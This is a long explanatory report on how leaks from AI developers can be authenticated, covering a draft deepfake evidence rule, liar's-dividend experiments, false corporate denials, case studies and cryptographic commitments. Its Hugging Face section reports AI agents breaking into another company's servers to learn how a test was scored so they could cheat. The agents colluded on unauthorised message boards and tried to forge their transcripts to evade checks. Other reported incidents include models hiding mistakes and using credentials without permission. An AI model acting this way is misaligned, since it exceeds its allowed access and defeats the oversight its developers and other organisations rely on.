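Suppose a former employee of an AI company sues over their dismissal and offers a recording of a manager ordering staff to hide the 12% result. A colleague identifies the manager's voice. The company argues only that voices are easy to clone, so its challenge fails at the first step and the ordinary rule applies.

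Suppose the company also has an expert who found a suspicious break in the background sound. After weighing all the evidence, the judge puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 40 percent. The jury could probably still hear it under Rule 901, because a reasonable juror might believe the colleague, but the judge would exclude it under the draft rule. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, since a good fake can deceive an honest witness.

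The draft covers text as well as images and sound, so it could apply to a forged memo. It requires challengers to give reasonable notice before the trial, unless the court decides otherwise. Brinsa describes a version from September 2026 that would let the challenger dispute an item before the jury even after the judge had admitted it.

That month Capra also proposed a list of facts that might help a challenger pass the first step. They include missing metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and known use of generative AI tools by the person offering the item. Many honest leaks would have several of these features. An insider may have removed metadata to avoid being identified, and almost anyone who works at an AI company uses its tools. A judge would still decide whether the facts in a particular case were enough, but insiders would be safer relying on a copy the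 company produced under a court order.

### What the survey of judges counted

Before changing the rules, the committee wanted to know how often the problem arises. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 responses, a rate of 45 percent, and reported the results in March.

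Fifteen judges said that litigants had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording in their cases as a deepfake. Ten had seen this once, one had seen it twice and four had seen it three or four times, which makes 24 to 28 challenges over two years. Another 914 judges had seen none, and two did not answer.

The survey asked the 914 whether they would want the challenger to support a claim of fakery before they looked into it further. Of the 905 who answered, 745 (82 percent) said yes. Many would want at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, while others would accept a good argument. Among judges who had experienced a challenge, eight had required initial support and nine had not. These counts include the two judges who had skipped the earlier question.

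Fakes may be common in court even though the survey found few challenges, because successful fakes go unchallenged. If litigants had offered these judges 200 fakes and opponents had challenged 20 of them, along with five genuine recordings, the survey would have found 25 challenges. It would also have found 25 if nobody had offered any fakes and opponents had wrongly challenged 25 genuine recordings.

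The survey left out state courts, which hear most American family disputes, and did not cover memos, emails or chat logs, the usual material of a corporate leak. Some challenges never lead to a written ruling, and the committee learned of the Texas case only because a judge mentioned it in a response.

### Should the rules change now?

Capra argued for acting early because rulemaking is slow. A draft released for public comment in spring 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. Judges see many disputes about authenticity and may learn to handle them better than jurors who see only one. The draft would also settle the argument in *Matter of M.S.* for federal courts by making clear that an unsupported claim that evidence is fake is not enough.

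More fundamentally, judges and jurors may not be able to tell real from synthetic media well enough. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three scholars at Florida State argue that the federal rules tacitly assume they can. The draft rule would only partly help, because it moves the decision from jurors to a judge who may be no better at recognising a fake. Its main advantage is that the judge can demand evidence about the file's history.

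Edward Cheng, a law professor, sees no need for a new rule. He argues that if deepfakes become common, jurors will no longer trust a recording by itself and will ask who is vouching for it. Courts already use cross-examination and expert witnesses to deal with other evidence that jurors tend to overrate, such as eyewitness identification. Capra replied that many jurors could be fooled before their expectations adjusted. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeals court applied the draft's first principle without a new rule. It upheld the use of a video because the defendant had called it a deepfake but offered no evidence.

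In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not yet warranted. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cited the small number of known cases and the survey. The committee planned to keep improving the draft in case it was needed, and to hear from technical experts in the autumn.

The experts spoke in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the judges she did not expect that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. She also said that each company has its own watermarking system, so no single check works for all of them. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media.

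Both have worked on systems for labelling AI content, so they know the difficulties well, but Anderson's remark was a forecast. Norder's claim is slightly stronger than the experiments on human detection support. Participants in those experiments usually did somewhat better than guessing, though not by enough to help a court much.

The warnings had not led to a rule by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported around the start of November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI evidence. Lawyers had objected to the burden on litigants, and there was still no agreement on how to define AI. Rule 901 therefore still applies unchanged.

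### Canada's guidance for judges

In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council issued non-binding guidance on how judges should use existing law, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The Council warns judges about fabricated evidence that passes as genuine and genuine evidence that someone dismisses as fake. It advises them to assess claims of fakery against the other evidence in the case, without dismissing such claims or accepting them merely because the technology to fake evidence exists.

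The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in Ontario. The court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. An American judge would reach the same result under the first step of draft Rule 901(c).

The two approaches differ once a challenger has real evidence that an item is forged. The American draft would then require the other side to prove to the judge that the item is probably authentic. Canada's guidance has no such requirement, and Canadian law sets a low threshold for admitting electronic documents, similar to Rule 901's. A doubtful recording is therefore more likely to be heard in a Canadian court, where the judge or jury can give it little weight. This helps an honest insider whose only copy has a poor chain of custody, but it also helps forgers. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks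 developing faster than Canada's rules* that Canadian litigators expect more deepfakes and more false accusations of fakery.

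## Can a company dismiss a genuine leak as fake?

A judge can make a company support its claim that evidence is fake, but a reporter cannot. If a newspaper published the hypothetical evaluation report, the company's press office could call it an AI forgery in one sentence, and the newspaper might need weeks to prove it was genuine.

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty party gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. They argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because people who have learned that any recording might be synthetic find it easier to doubt a real one.

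*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Videos explaining what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do made participants more likely to call online news false but no better at telling false items from genuine ones.

A denial can help a company even if few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, points out that an unconvincing claim of fakery can still delay a case and force expensive disputes between experts. An AI company might only need an editor to hold the story until the public loses interest in the model's release.

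### Experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and others saw none. One version of the reply appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

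Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect.

| Experiment | Form of the scandal | Reply appealing to uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
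| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of participants who read about the scandal but saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who also saw a false denial, 32 to 34 percent said so. The denials reduced this share among supporters of the opposing party as well as the politician's own.

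The evidence that people believed the denials is weaker. In the last experiment, 44 percent of participants who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no consistent effect on belief. Some participants may have liked the politician better for fighting back.

These results are bad news for insiders, because most leaks from AI companies are text. But the participants read short accounts of a remark, not an internal report with details that colleagues could confirm, and no company took part in the experiments. A fact-check can also remove the benefit of a false denial, according to another experiment by the same researchers.

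Calling a story misinformation may add little to an ordinary denial. In an experiment with 2,996 people, it raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology and by 0.06 compared with a plain denial, though the second difference could be due to chance. Companies could benefit from lying long before deepfakes, and this experiment does not show that they benefit more now.

### Does video still resist denial?

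A later experiment suggests that false denials can work against video too. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, then a written statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Participants recruited through German-language websites were unlikely to know either politician.

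People who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.39 out of 7, compared with 2.97 after an apology. The ratings for the other politician were 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, though for one clip the average answer only reached "undecided".

The two sets of results do not directly conflict, because Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms the accusation and may lower a politician's ratings on its own. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference that Grohmann and colleagues found. An experiment that also tested silence would show whether the deepfake claim helped or the apology hurt.

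Both studies are also old, given how quickly video generators have improved. Grohmann and colleagues collected their answers in early 2024, before convincing synthetic video was common. Schiff and colleagues found that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between their two video experiments. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, they suggested that growing awareness might make false claims more effective. People already doubt some real footage without prompting. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that participants often mistook authentic videos of scandals for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. The 2021 finding that video is hard to discredit by calling it fake is therefore a poor guide to how people would react now.

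### Genuine recordings called fake

In 2023 someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said opponents had made it with AI, but investigations showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of it, while only 1.9 percent accepted it.

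Many of those who replied argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, inside jokes and a satnav in the background. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now. Others distrusted Ardol, and popular replies to a controversial politician do not represent the public. His failure is therefore little reassurance to someone accusing a company with a good reputation.

An organisation's denial can also contradict what its own staff have said. In September 2025 Donald Trump said a video of objects being thrown from the White House was AI-made after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). The team's earlier response gave reporters a reason to reject his explanation without forensic analysis. A company runs the same risk if an engineer confirms a leaked report to one reporter before the press office denies it to another.

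In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, lawyers for the victim's family wanted to question Elon Musk on claims he had been recorded making about the company's driver-assistance software. Tesla replied that he could not remember the details and that many deepfakes of him existed. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

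### Confirming, denying or saying nothing

If the evaluation report is genuine, the company can confirm it and argue about what it means. It might publish a second test showing that the model complied with only 2% of harmful requests once engineers had added safeguards. AI companies have confirmed some leaks. But confirming the report removes any doubt that it is real and invites questions about why the company kept it secret.

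A false denial avoids those questions only as long as nobody disproves it. Suppose confirming the report would cost the company $10 million in lost business, while a false denial would cost $2 million if it succeeded and $40 million if it were exposed. Denying is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 21 percent.

The chance that a false denial will be exposed depends heavily on how many people know the truth. If 40 employees opened the report before it leaked, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of publicly contradicting the company, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will. If only five opened it, the chance is 5 percent. Real employees influence one another, so one person speaking out may encourage others, while fear of dismissal may keep them all quiet. A source can also hold back some documents, so the company can't be sure which denials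 the source could disprove. A lawsuit over something else may also reveal the original file years later.

### When a false denial is unlawful

SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also bans large developers from making misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. If the 5% limit was part of the framework, calling the report fake and insisting that the model had met every limit could break the law. Saying only that "this document is a forgery" is harder to classify, because it mentions neither a risk nor the framework. A false denial about an ordinary consumer harm would probably fall outside the law. Only California's attorney general can enforce the ban.

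In the United States, a company that dismisses a genuine leak as fake can break securities law if the leak matters to investors. Rule 10b-5 forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities, if the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company repeatedly denied being in merger talks while the talks were going on. The Supreme Court ruled that such denials could be unlawful if a reasonable investor would have considered the talks important. One failed safety test might not be that important to investors, but one that threatened the release of a company's main product could be.

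The rule also applies to shares in private companies. Shareholders in a listed company generally have an easier case, because courts can presume that a public lie affected the share price and that investors relied on that price. If a company has filed to list, investors who buy its shares once the registration statement takes effect can also sue over material falsehoods in that document, usually without proving intent to deceive. A press statement is not normally part of the document, but a company that has told newspapers the report is fake would find it awkward to tell investors about the same failed test.

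If the company publicly accuses a particular employee of forging the report, that person may also be able to sue for defamation.

### How to read the company's answer

These risks give a company a reason to make a narrower statement, such as "this document does not reflect our safety process", instead of lying outright. If the report were a forgery, the company could safely say so, and would usually want to. The illustrative figures below start from a 20 percent probability that the report is genuine.

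| Company's response | Chance if the report is genuine | Chance if it is forged | New probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it a forgery | 10% | 65% | 4% |
| Criticises it without disputing its authenticity | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Declines to comment | 30% | 25% | 23% |

When the report is genuine, the company confirms it in the remaining 10 percent of cases. Silence changes the estimate very little because many companies refuse to discuss any leak, genuine or forged. *Basic v. Levinson* gives them a legal reason for this policy. It treats "no comment" as silence, which is lawful under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to disclose. Companies preparing to list their shares are especially cautious because the law restricts what they may say to promote the sale.

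A company may also give a narrow answer for innocent reasons. CBS showed the Killian memos to the White House on the day of its 2004 broadcast, and a spokesman discussed them without disputing their authenticity. The programme's producers took this as confirmation, but the White House had had the memos for only a few hours and could not easily have known whether a dead officer had written them. A reporter should give the company enough time to search its files, then ask directly whether the team produced a report with that title and whether it contained the 12% figure.

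A claim of fakery can't be checked if it doesn't identify what is fake. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron complained about AI-generated images after riots in France in October 2026, but didn't identify them. If an AI company says that "parts" of a leaked report are synthetic, a reporter can ask which sentences it means and whether an independent examiner may compare them with the original. If the company says the report never existed, it has no original to show, but it could let the examiner search its mail system. A refusal is only modest evidence that the report is genuine, because the company may be protecting trade secrets.

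### Planted fakes

Someone who wants to discredit a true account can give a reporter a forged document that supports it, then expose the forgery. Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to make such traps more effective against news organisations. An AI company could also plant false documents on its own servers, as Macron's campaign said it had done in 2017, and an honest insider might leak one without realising it was false.

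False testimony alone can be a trap, even without a forged document. In November 2017 a woman falsely told The Washington Post that Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, had made her pregnant when she was 15. The Post had already published other women's accusations that Moore had pursued them when they were teenagers. Reporters found inconsistencies in her story and an online post in which she seemed to announce a job fighting the "liberal" media. They then saw her enter the offices of Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover stings on journalists. The Post reported the attempted deception instead of her story. If it had published her claim, Moore's supporters could have used the hoax to discredit the other women.

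The best defence is a story that would still hold up if any one document were discredited. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model failed its test. A leaked report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises this to 71 percent, but if the reporter learns that the report was planted, the estimate falls back to 20 percent. If two independent witnesses also say the model failed, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, the estimate is 98 percent with the report and 86 percent without it. But if the person who supplied the forgery also introduced the witnesses, the reporter has to discount them too.

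A reporter who already believes the story has to be especially careful, because a planted document is designed to fit what the reporter has heard. If the reporter publishes which evidence each claim depends on, the company will find it harder to use one fake to dismiss everything else. Newsrooms can deter some hoaxers by agreeing with each source in advance that confidentiality ends if the source knowingly lies. The agreement should still protect an insider who passes on a planted file in good faith.

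## How have disclosures about AI companies been authenticated so far?

In the best-known leaks of documents from AI companies, the company soon admitted that the document was genuine, so people argued mainly about what it meant and who had known of it. Unnamed employees' claims and accounts of whole incidents have been much harder to confirm or refute.

### Documents that the company confirmed

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Most of the people who could have confirmed the arrangement were therefore barred from discussing it, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, was free to talk because he had left without signing. He said publicly that he had given up his equity.

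Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon confirmed that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained 2023 company papers, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. The signature is some evidence against his account, but chief executives often sign long legal papers without reading every clause. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

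In August 2025 Reuters reported on a document of more than 200 pages about what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but called those passages mistakes that contradicted its policies. Reuters also reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which makes Meta's explanation harder to believe. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so a reporter who had seen the document but kept no copy would have had trouble proving that the passages had existed.

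In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, posted the third document, a long text about the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. He had obtained it by prompting Claude to reproduce it many times and keeping the wording that recurred. Language models often invent documents, but an invention usually changes between attempts, so the repetition suggested that Claude had memorised a real text. The repetition could not show who had written the text, and the attempts were not independent evidence because they all came from the same model.

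Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed within days that the text extracted from Claude was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said such extractions were not always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful. Anthropic published a revised version of the document in January 2026. Readers could compare it with the extracted text, but any difference might have come from errors in Claude's recall or from Anthropic's later edits.

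### Two sets of records on the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders know more about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face than about any other incident inside an AI company. Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had little reason to falsely admit to something so damaging, and each organisation had records the other did not control.

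OpenAI then let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work at its offices for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

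The investigation changed the public explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents were looking for a way to cheat without losing marks. Investigators could have used Hugging Face's logs to learn what the agents did on its servers, but not to determine their motive.

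The investigators worked mainly from two collections of data, and OpenAI supplied both.

| Subject | What the investigators could see | What they took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, with no sign of redaction | OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing |
| Agents' messages | Over 70,000 messages and files from the main board | OpenAI's estimate that this board held at least 95 percent of the messages sent through the same system |
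| Events from 26 June to 6 July | One transcript | OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps |
| The main model involved | Its transcripts, but not the model itself | OpenAI's statement that its own researchers could not use the model either |

The investigators could test some of this by comparing the collections with each other. On the early visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that had used the board for other purposes could easily have been missing. After the investigators pointed out such gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced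 well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

Like a spot check of leaked files, this test could easily miss a small gap. If 5 percent of the messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would miss them all only about 0.6 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, it would miss them all 61 percent of the time. The check was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld a large part of the agents' activity that week, but it could not rule out a few missing transcripts.

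OpenAI's transcripts showed agents losing access on 13 July, which matched the date Hugging Face separately gave for cutting them off. But the investigators relied on the two companies' own timelines for some technical details of the attack.

### When the suspects can edit the evidence

The agents had also tried to forge their transcripts because they wrongly believed that software would check them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts showed at least one command that differed from the one the agent had run. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but a subtle forgery would have been hard to see.

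The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the messages and could have changed or deleted some of them. The investigators thought this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and every deletion attempt the investigators saw had failed.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes the team did not notice for some time. For example, it left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators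 never caught it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

These weaknesses affect some of the report's findings more than others. The findings that the message board existed and that the attack happened do not depend on the model's judgement, because the team read some of the messages and transcripts themselves and the attack had affected Hugging Face. The estimates of how many agents did what, and the descriptions of typical motives, depend much more on the model's judgement.

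### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The investigation did not cover the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

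OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the terms. It allowed the team to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

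Readers disagreed about how much these terms mattered. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* said no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

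The critics are right about the terms, but a company's control over a report is more reason to doubt that it is complete than to doubt the findings it includes. OpenAI had no reason to insert evidence that its agents had tried to falsify their records, so readers can put considerable trust in the damaging findings. They can be much less confident that nothing worse happened outside the agreed dates.

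Evidence of other activity soon appeared. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Anyone can claim to be an OpenAI agent on a public website, so the claim alone was weak evidence of where the posts came from. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the posts with its agents' transcripts. Blumenthal asked the company whether it had given METR any data about the site, and when it had learned that its agents were using such sites.

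### Claims from unnamed employees

Blumenthal also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark came without a document, date or example, so readers could do little to check it.

A week after the senator's letter, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the past year. Models had hidden mistakes, used credentials without permission and found ways to communicate between training environments that were meant to be separate, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). Several OpenAI researchers had also told METR's team that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Those researchers may have included Time's source, but the company disclosed the six incidents. The remark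 was vague enough that almost any earlier incident would have fitted it. The disclosure supports the general claim but does not show how many incidents occurred, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

In November 2026 Reuters reported more detailed claims, which Radar Digital's *OpenAI* summarises. Five people familiar with OpenAI said employees had warned its leaders and board about weak security for years, in some cases since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said the company kept many projects in one shared code repository, where staff could see technical details of work unrelated to their jobs. Three of the five also said changes to internal testing tools had not always gone through regular security reviews.

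OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it had neglected security. It said that the shared repository did not contain all its code or its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also said that it kept most of its more sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. OpenAI thereby confirmed that the repository existed but disputed its importance. The company said that it now reviews the testing tools periodically, which does not contradict a claim about the past.

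Reuters' five sources are stronger evidence than one would be, but readers cannot tell whether the five saw the problems separately or heard about them from the same colleague. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier said on the record, in a June 2024 interview, that he had written an internal memo about poor security and shared it with board members. His account makes it more likely that such warnings reached the board, but it adds little if he was also one of the five.

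### Three dismissals and two explanations

In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

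OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals of the three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give specific reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the three had given company information, some of it about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. A company can have good reasons to protect such details even from a group it has invited in, because they could help competitors or thieves if they spread.

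The three gave their own account in a public letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni, who had worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

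Nobody disputes that the letter is authentic, because the three posted it under their own names and OpenAI replied to it. Its claims are harder to verify. Korbak's conversation may have left no record. Wang's request to the IT department probably left one, but OpenAI would hold it. METR should have its own copies of whatever Korbak sent in writing, so a court in an employment case could compare them with the company's rules and with what his managers had approved. Even that might not reveal the company's motive, because an employee can break a genuine rule while doing useful safety work, and the employer may enforce that rule only against critics.

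OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. Two disputes are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when the employer has given few details about either.

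Whichever side is right, staff who deal with outside evaluators now have good reason to be cautious. An employee whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions may not have permission to answer all of them, and California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report a danger. Employees would be safer with written instructions on what to share and a channel that leaves a copy of each message at both organisations. If a dispute arose, the evaluator's copy would show exactly what the employee had sent.

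Caution could also make evaluations less accurate. METR's team spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled its data. An evaluator may mistake 285 transcripts for a complete set if they don't know that someone chose them by searching for signs of an intrusion. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or limit outsiders' access. OpenAI told reporters that it had not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

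### Which methods did the work

The companies confirmed that the three leaked documents were genuine, which settled the question faster than any forensic test could have. This still left open whether Altman knew about the equity clause and what status Meta's rules had, because a company can confirm a document and still give a favourable account of how it came to exist.

Having several sources helped most when at least one could speak openly, as Kokotajlo did. Readers have to rely on Reuters' judgement that its sources for the security warnings at OpenAI were credible and separate.

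Independent access produced by far the most detail. It also corrected part of the company's account, which a leaked memo or a company's confirmation is unlikely to do. But METR's team needed OpenAI's agreement to investigate, and OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the result. METR explained that companies also had a say over its use of non-public evidence when it studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report published in May 2026.

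None of the public accounts of these cases mentions cryptographic checks such as DKIM verification, trusted timestamps or zero-knowledge proofs. Reporters may have checked signatures privately and not disclosed it to protect a source. More often, they probably had no signatures to check because the evidence was spoken or unsigned. A signature would also add little once a company has confirmed a document.

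The known cases make company confirmation look more dependable than it is, because newsrooms rarely publish leaks they cannot verify and rarely write about forgeries they have rejected. Suppose reporters receive 50 genuine leaks. Companies confirm 10, reporters verify 5 more without company help, and they drop the other 35. Companies would then have confirmed two-thirds of the published leaks but only a fifth of all the genuine ones.

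The cases also come from a few American companies that get heavy press coverage, and five of the seven below concern OpenAI. None of them centered on one secret test result that the company had a strong reason to deny, such as the hypothetical evaluation report. Meta and OpenAI confirmed embarrassing documents, but by then reporters had copies or former employees were already talking.

| Disclosure | Form | Who checked it, and how | Company's response | What remains disputed |
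|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Legal papers and former employees' accounts | Vox, with documents and a named witness | Confirmed the clause on equity | Whether Altman knew about it |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal document | Reuters, by asking Meta | Confirmed the document and removed passages | Whether the passages were mistakes or policy |
| Claude's character document, 2025 | Text recovered from the model | Weiss, by comparing repeated outputs | Confirmed that it was based on a real document | The exact original wording |
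| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Company statements, transcripts and messages | METR and Redwood, with access to OpenAI's data | Admitted responsibility | What happened outside the agreed dates |
| Earlier incidents at OpenAI, 2026 | Unnamed employee's remark | No known outside check of the remark itself | Disclosed six incidents | How many others there were |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Public letter and posts | Reporters, by asking both sides | Confirmed the dismissals | The reasons for them |
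| OpenAI security warnings, 2026 | Accounts from five unnamed people | Reuters, by comparing sources | Denied neglecting security | How serious the weaknesses were, and whether any remain |

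## Could AI developers' records be made checkable before anyone leaks them?

Outsiders know that the leaked OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic documents are genuine because the companies admitted it. They wouldn't need such an admission if a developer gave them a cryptographic fingerprint of each record when it was made, while keeping the record itself private. Anyone who later obtained a leaked copy could compare it with the fingerprint, which would reveal a forgery or any change the company had made to the record since.

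*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the record, and binding, meaning the company cannot later pass off a different record as the original. A hash has both properties if the company first adds a long random number to the file, as a newspaper can when it publishes the hash of a leak. To open the commitment, the company reveals the file and the number, and it can reveal them to a regulator alone.

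### One fingerprint for many records

A large company makes too many records to publish a hash for each. Tamper-evident logs, in which outsiders can detect any later change or deletion, usually solve this with a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root.

In the toy version below, fingerprints run from 0 to 99. To combine two of them, the software triples the left one, adds the right one and keeps the last two digits, so 14 and 50 give 92. The hypothetical evaluation report is record 3, and its fingerprint is 31.

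| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 14, 50, 31, 77, 8, 63, 25, 90 |
| Pairs | 92, 70, 87, 65 |
| Groups of four | 46, 26 |
| Root | 64 |

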